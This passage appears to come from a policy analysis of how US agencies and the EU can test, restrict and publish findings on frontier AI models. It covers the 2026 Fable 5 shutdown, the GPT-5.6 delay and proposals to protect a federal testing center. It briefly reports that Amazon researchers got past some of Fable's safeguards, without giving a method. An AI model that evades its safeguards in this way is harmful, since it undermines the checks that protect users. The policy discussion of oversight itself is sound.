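| Authority | FAA managers overruled their own specialists | Before 2002 no government body regularly inspected audits | No, because the staff also need power to act |

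Government supervisors would have to be able to repeat an AI auditor's tests and understand how a model, its safeguards and its users affect one another. Otherwise, specialists could each approve their own part and miss a danger that appears only when the parts interact, as happened with MCAS.

Inspecting AI audits could take fewer people than supervising company audits. If the government inspected one audit a year at each of six developers, and each inspection took four people two months, the work would total 48 person-months a year, or four full-time employees. With so few audits, inspectors could examine every one instead of a sample.

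But four people could not cover every subject. Two specialists in each of eight fields, such as cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and agent behavior, would make 16 people, not counting managers, lawyers and incident investigators. Those 16 would be most of the staff the center can probably afford on $10 million a year. The office's minimum size would therefore depend more on the range of skills it needs than on the number of audits.

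The supervisors would also need to know when a developer changed a model after an audit, since the audit could become outdated, as the FAA's understanding of MCAS did in 2016. A developer should have to report such changes directly to the government as well as to its auditor, and a government specialist should decide whether the earlier findings still apply.

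## Legal powers, independence and publication

Besides specialists who can spot flaws in a frontier model, a federal body needs access to the evidence, someone to act on its findings, and a way to inform the model's users. The Commerce Department's center needs a developer's consent to see the evidence, and it has no legal power to act on what it finds. It has published very little since June 2026.

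A body like this can still verify some claims. When a developer wants help, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent, skilled testers can find weaknesses and the developer can fix them without any law requiring it. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, as Transformer points out, but it publishes results about named American models and works closely with British agencies that can use those results.

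Legal powers matter most when a developer would prefer not to know or share a test's results. The developer could offer an older version of the model, allow only a very short test or withhold its logs. A tester without legal powers could then report only that it couldn't check the developer's claim. If the tester also couldn't publish, customers would not learn that the claim was unchecked.

### What US law allows

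As of December 2026, no federal law requires a developer to let the government test a frontier model. Access under the center's agreements and Trump's June order is voluntary, and so are the promises in the White House Accord. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report of December 4. The deadline makes this promise easier to check, but missing it would not break any law.

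The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broader power to demand information. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer detailed questions even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI and xAI, how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions for children and teenagers. If the FTC suspects an unfair or deceptive practice, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which, much like a subpoena, requires a company to provide documents and testimony and can be enforced in court.

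These powers are well suited to checking claims about a developer's procedures. If a company advertised that it had tested a model for biological dangers before release, the FTC could demand the test logs, question the staff who ran the tests and treat a false statement as deception. The powers are less useful for finding out what a model can do. The FTC probably couldn't demand a working copy of a model without safeguards, and it would need the center's testers to examine one. It also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It has to obtain an order against the company first, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it.

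### Export controls on a model

Export controls let the Commerce Department restrict who can access a model, but Congress did not design them for testing models. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a license for certain exports. The letter covered the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and applied to all foreign persons worldwide, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The department fairly often sends such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment for China, and does not publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

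Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. A 2018 law lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

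Mayer Brown saw problems with this reasoning. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export, and most people use Fable remotely. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power now. The rules on military intelligence apply to particular countries, but the letter applied to all countries. The firm did accept that the models' reported hacking skills gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies.

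An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls on June 30, so a court may never decide whether they were legal.

One advantage of export controls over the June order's voluntary framework is that they could reach a model that a developer uses internally and never intends to release, since the letter covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. But officials would have to know the model existed, and the developer might be the only one who could tell them.

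### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has had much stronger powers since August 2, 2026, when the enforcement provisions of the EU's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models. The Commission enforces them through its AI Office. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when those documents are not enough, or when it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through the ordinary interface or other technical means, including source code. The article does not mention weights by name, so a developer might dispute having to provide them.

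If an evaluation raises serious concerns, Article 93 lets the Commission request that the developer reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined under Article 101, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to refusing access to a model, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion for doing so.

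| Power | The center | FTC | Commerce export controls | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | No | Yes | Yes, to enforce export rules | Yes (Article 91) |
| Demand a model for testing | No | Doubtful | No, though a license could depend on it | Yes (Article 92) |
| Stop people from using a model | No | Only through a court or a long legal case | Yes for foreign users, but on disputed grounds | Yes, within the EU (Article 93) |
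| Fine a developer | No | Usually only for breaking an earlier order | Yes, for exporting without a license | Yes (Article 101) |

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the Commission has used these powers in their first four months, because it does not have to announce a demand for documents. Fines will take longer, since the Commission must first send a developer its preliminary findings and let the developer respond. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the act.

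OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, under which they send the AI Office a report on the risks of each of their most advanced models. This gives European officials regular information about American models and a legal way to follow up if a report looks incomplete.

The EU's powers have gaps too. The act generally does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it might not have applied to the prototype behind the Hugging Face incident. The AI Office is also part of the Commission, which negotiates trade with the United States, so the office could face political pressure of its own.

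### Who decided on Fable and Mythos

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organizations, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Anthropic's relations with the security agencies were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic had added about 50 more. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

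That week, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes and no earlier warning. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to do either and that the administration acted reluctantly (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Lutnick's letter arrived just after 5 p.m. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, and by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

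The center's staff seem to have tested the model days earlier, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Transformer concluded this work had little influence on the decision. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, testified to Congress in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When a lawmaker asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the center. He also said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

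Kessler spoke publicly under his own name, but he was defending his department and did not say what the center had found. Both accounts may be partly right. Officials could have learned from the center's tests that the underlying model was very good at hacking, and acted because of Amazon's warning. But the center could hardly have judged in a single day how serious Amazon's discovery was.

Anthropic disputes that the safeguards' failure was serious. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write one demonstration of an attack, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If so, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards whose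 failure other officials had treated as an emergency. But the statement comes from the company under review and does not give the date of the tests, and the center has not published its own account.

The center had a clearer role in reopening access. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the Monday after the order. The department let selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted all the controls four days later. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles were also pressing for a settlement,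 so outsiders can't tell how much the test results influenced the decision.

### The two-week delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 without any legal order to do so. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the government's request and a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that a limited release was "not our preferred long term model." A limited preview started the next day. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the roughly 20 companies taking part. OpenAI said only that it was limiting the release at the government's request and had told the government which companies were participating.

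On July 7 the administration cleared the model for broad release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cites one unnamed source for the clearance, reported that the center had done the testing and that OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington. Reuters said in *OpenAI gets US govt's approval for broad rollout of advanced GPT-5.6 model* that it could not immediately verify the story. OpenAI released the model on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

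Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, and he called the government's technical capabilities "impressive," according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). This is the best public evidence that federal testing affected a leading American model in 2026, but it is fairly weak, because Altman had good reason to be polite and other agencies may have requested some of the changes. Transformer also considered the center's role in this decision peripheral. The center may have run the tests while others decided how to act on the results.

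OpenAI had been working with the administration since before the order against Anthropic, according to Axios' source. But when OpenAI agreed to limit the release, the government had just forced Anthropic's models offline. Kessler later told lawmakers that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. That threat makes companies more likely to cooperate with the center, but Kessler's bureau decides when to use those tools and could use them for reasons unrelated to a test.

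### Changes of director

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the center, but he lost the job after four days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign once the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer reported that some people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of the company. Early accounts differed on whether he would leave the center altogether. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) first reported that he would, then corrected the story.

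Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department during Trump's first term, replaced Burns that month and resigned in July. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed his departure to MeriTalk. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director. Raman has authority within the department that an outsider would lack, but he also has to run the rest of NIST.

Burns's removal reflected a reasonable concern that a director who had recently left one developer might favor it, or seem to, when testing its competitors. But the department presumably knew his employment history when it hired him, and removing him was a drastic way to deal with a conflict it could have managed.

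### The halt in publication

On June 9, the day Fable came out, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the center to stop publishing its model reviews while the administration put the June order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

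In a June 26 letter released by his office, Sen. Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible." That wording would allow some secrecy.

Despite the halt, the center published reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. NIST dates the first to July 17, more than five weeks after the Journal's report. The instruction may have covered only American models, or officials may have made exceptions. In August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press story in La Nación.

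Officials have good reasons to keep some results secret. A report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers until the developer fixed the weakness. Exact results on weapons tasks could show a foreign government which American model is worth stealing.

But these reasons don't justify withholding everything. In July the center described the hacking abilities of Chinese models that anyone could already download or would soon be able to. Once a user removes the safeguards from such a model, nobody can restore them. A short summary about a closed American model would usually be less dangerous, because the developer can still change the model. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outside experts were able to correct many people's misreading of GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores because ARC Prize had published the details of both harnesses.

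### Reporting to the White House

In October Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The site cited a White House official who said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. A senior Commerce official told the site that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center. If so, Cairncross was already helping to manage the center when he reportedly told it to stop publishing.

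The Associated Press reported on November 8 that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The two reports have different sources and broadly agree, so some change is likely. It is less clear whether the three officials have moved or the arrangement is still informal.

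Supporters told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The Fable decision is a good argument for their view, because people with access to the White House made it within about a day and the center's staff appear to have had little say. A tester who could have explained to those people in person what Amazon's discovery did and did not prove might have been more useful than one who only wrote an excellent report.

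Critics fear that officials will alter the testing center's findings or tone them down to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argued that decisions with such large public consequences need a public explanation. The institute's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had warned in June that the administration's openness to outside interests undermines trust in its oversight of AI. The accounts of the testing center describe no case of anyone changing a test result, but the public would be unlikely to find out about one while the results remained secret.

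### Rules that would protect the center

A legal duty to publish a redacted summary of each evaluation would address the halt most directly. The summary could give the model version, the dates and subjects of the tests, any access the developer refused, the main conclusion, and whether the developer fixed what the testers found. The law could limit redactions to classified information, usable attack details and trade secrets, and require a named official to approve each one. In the Fable case, a summary would have shown whether the center agreed with Anthropic about its safeguards.

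Developers might share less if they expected unflattering results to be published. UK AISI has published such results about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and both companies have continued to work with it, which suggests that this problem is manageable. H.R. 9363 would take a more cautious approach and let the director decide whether to publish.

Reports to Congress would suit findings too dangerous to publish. The law on inspectors general, who investigate their own agencies, offers a model. An inspector general writes a report to Congress twice a year, and the head of the agency has 30 days to pass it on and may add comments but not change the text. For especially serious problems, the deadline is seven days. A similar rule would let the center's director warn Congress about a model even if the White House disagreed. Congress would still have to act on the warning. It asked questions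 in August, but publication had not resumed by November.

A fixed term for the director would make another four-day tenure less likely, but only if the law also limited the reasons for removal. The commissioner of labor statistics has a four-year term, yet Trump dismissed the commissioner in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from removal by the president, largely because the director had so much power. The legal case for protecting the center's director would be stronger, because the director would be a lower-ranking official with no power to regulate. That case would weaken if Congress later let the director block models.

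Congress could instead require advance notice and a written reason before anyone removes the director. That would be easier to defend in court, but it might not work. The law requires 30 days' notice before a president removes an inspector general, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving it. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

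Legal protection against dismissal for the director would not cover the staff. AIP's *The Week of June 8, 2026* (2026) reported that Trump removed civil service protections from about 8,000 federal workers in June 2026. If the administration also removed these protections from the center's senior testers, it could dismiss them much more easily over an unwelcome result.

Recusal rules would have offered a way to keep Burns. For a fixed period, he could have left decisions about Anthropic to a deputy whose authority the law set out in advance. Anthropic is one of the few frontier developers, so he would have missed an important part of the job. But he could still have supervised the tests of every other company's models, the work on Chinese systems and the hiring of staff. Federal ethics rules already require some recusals, and a published list of those that apply to the center's senior staff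 would let outsiders check that the staff were following them.

Recusal rules for the center would not cover most of the people who decided on Fable, because they worked elsewhere. To address that, Congress could require any official who restricts or clears a model to record what the center found, which companies had lobbied for the decision, and why the official followed or rejected the center's advice. The official could send Congress a classified version within a few days of the decision, so the requirement would not delay an emergency order.
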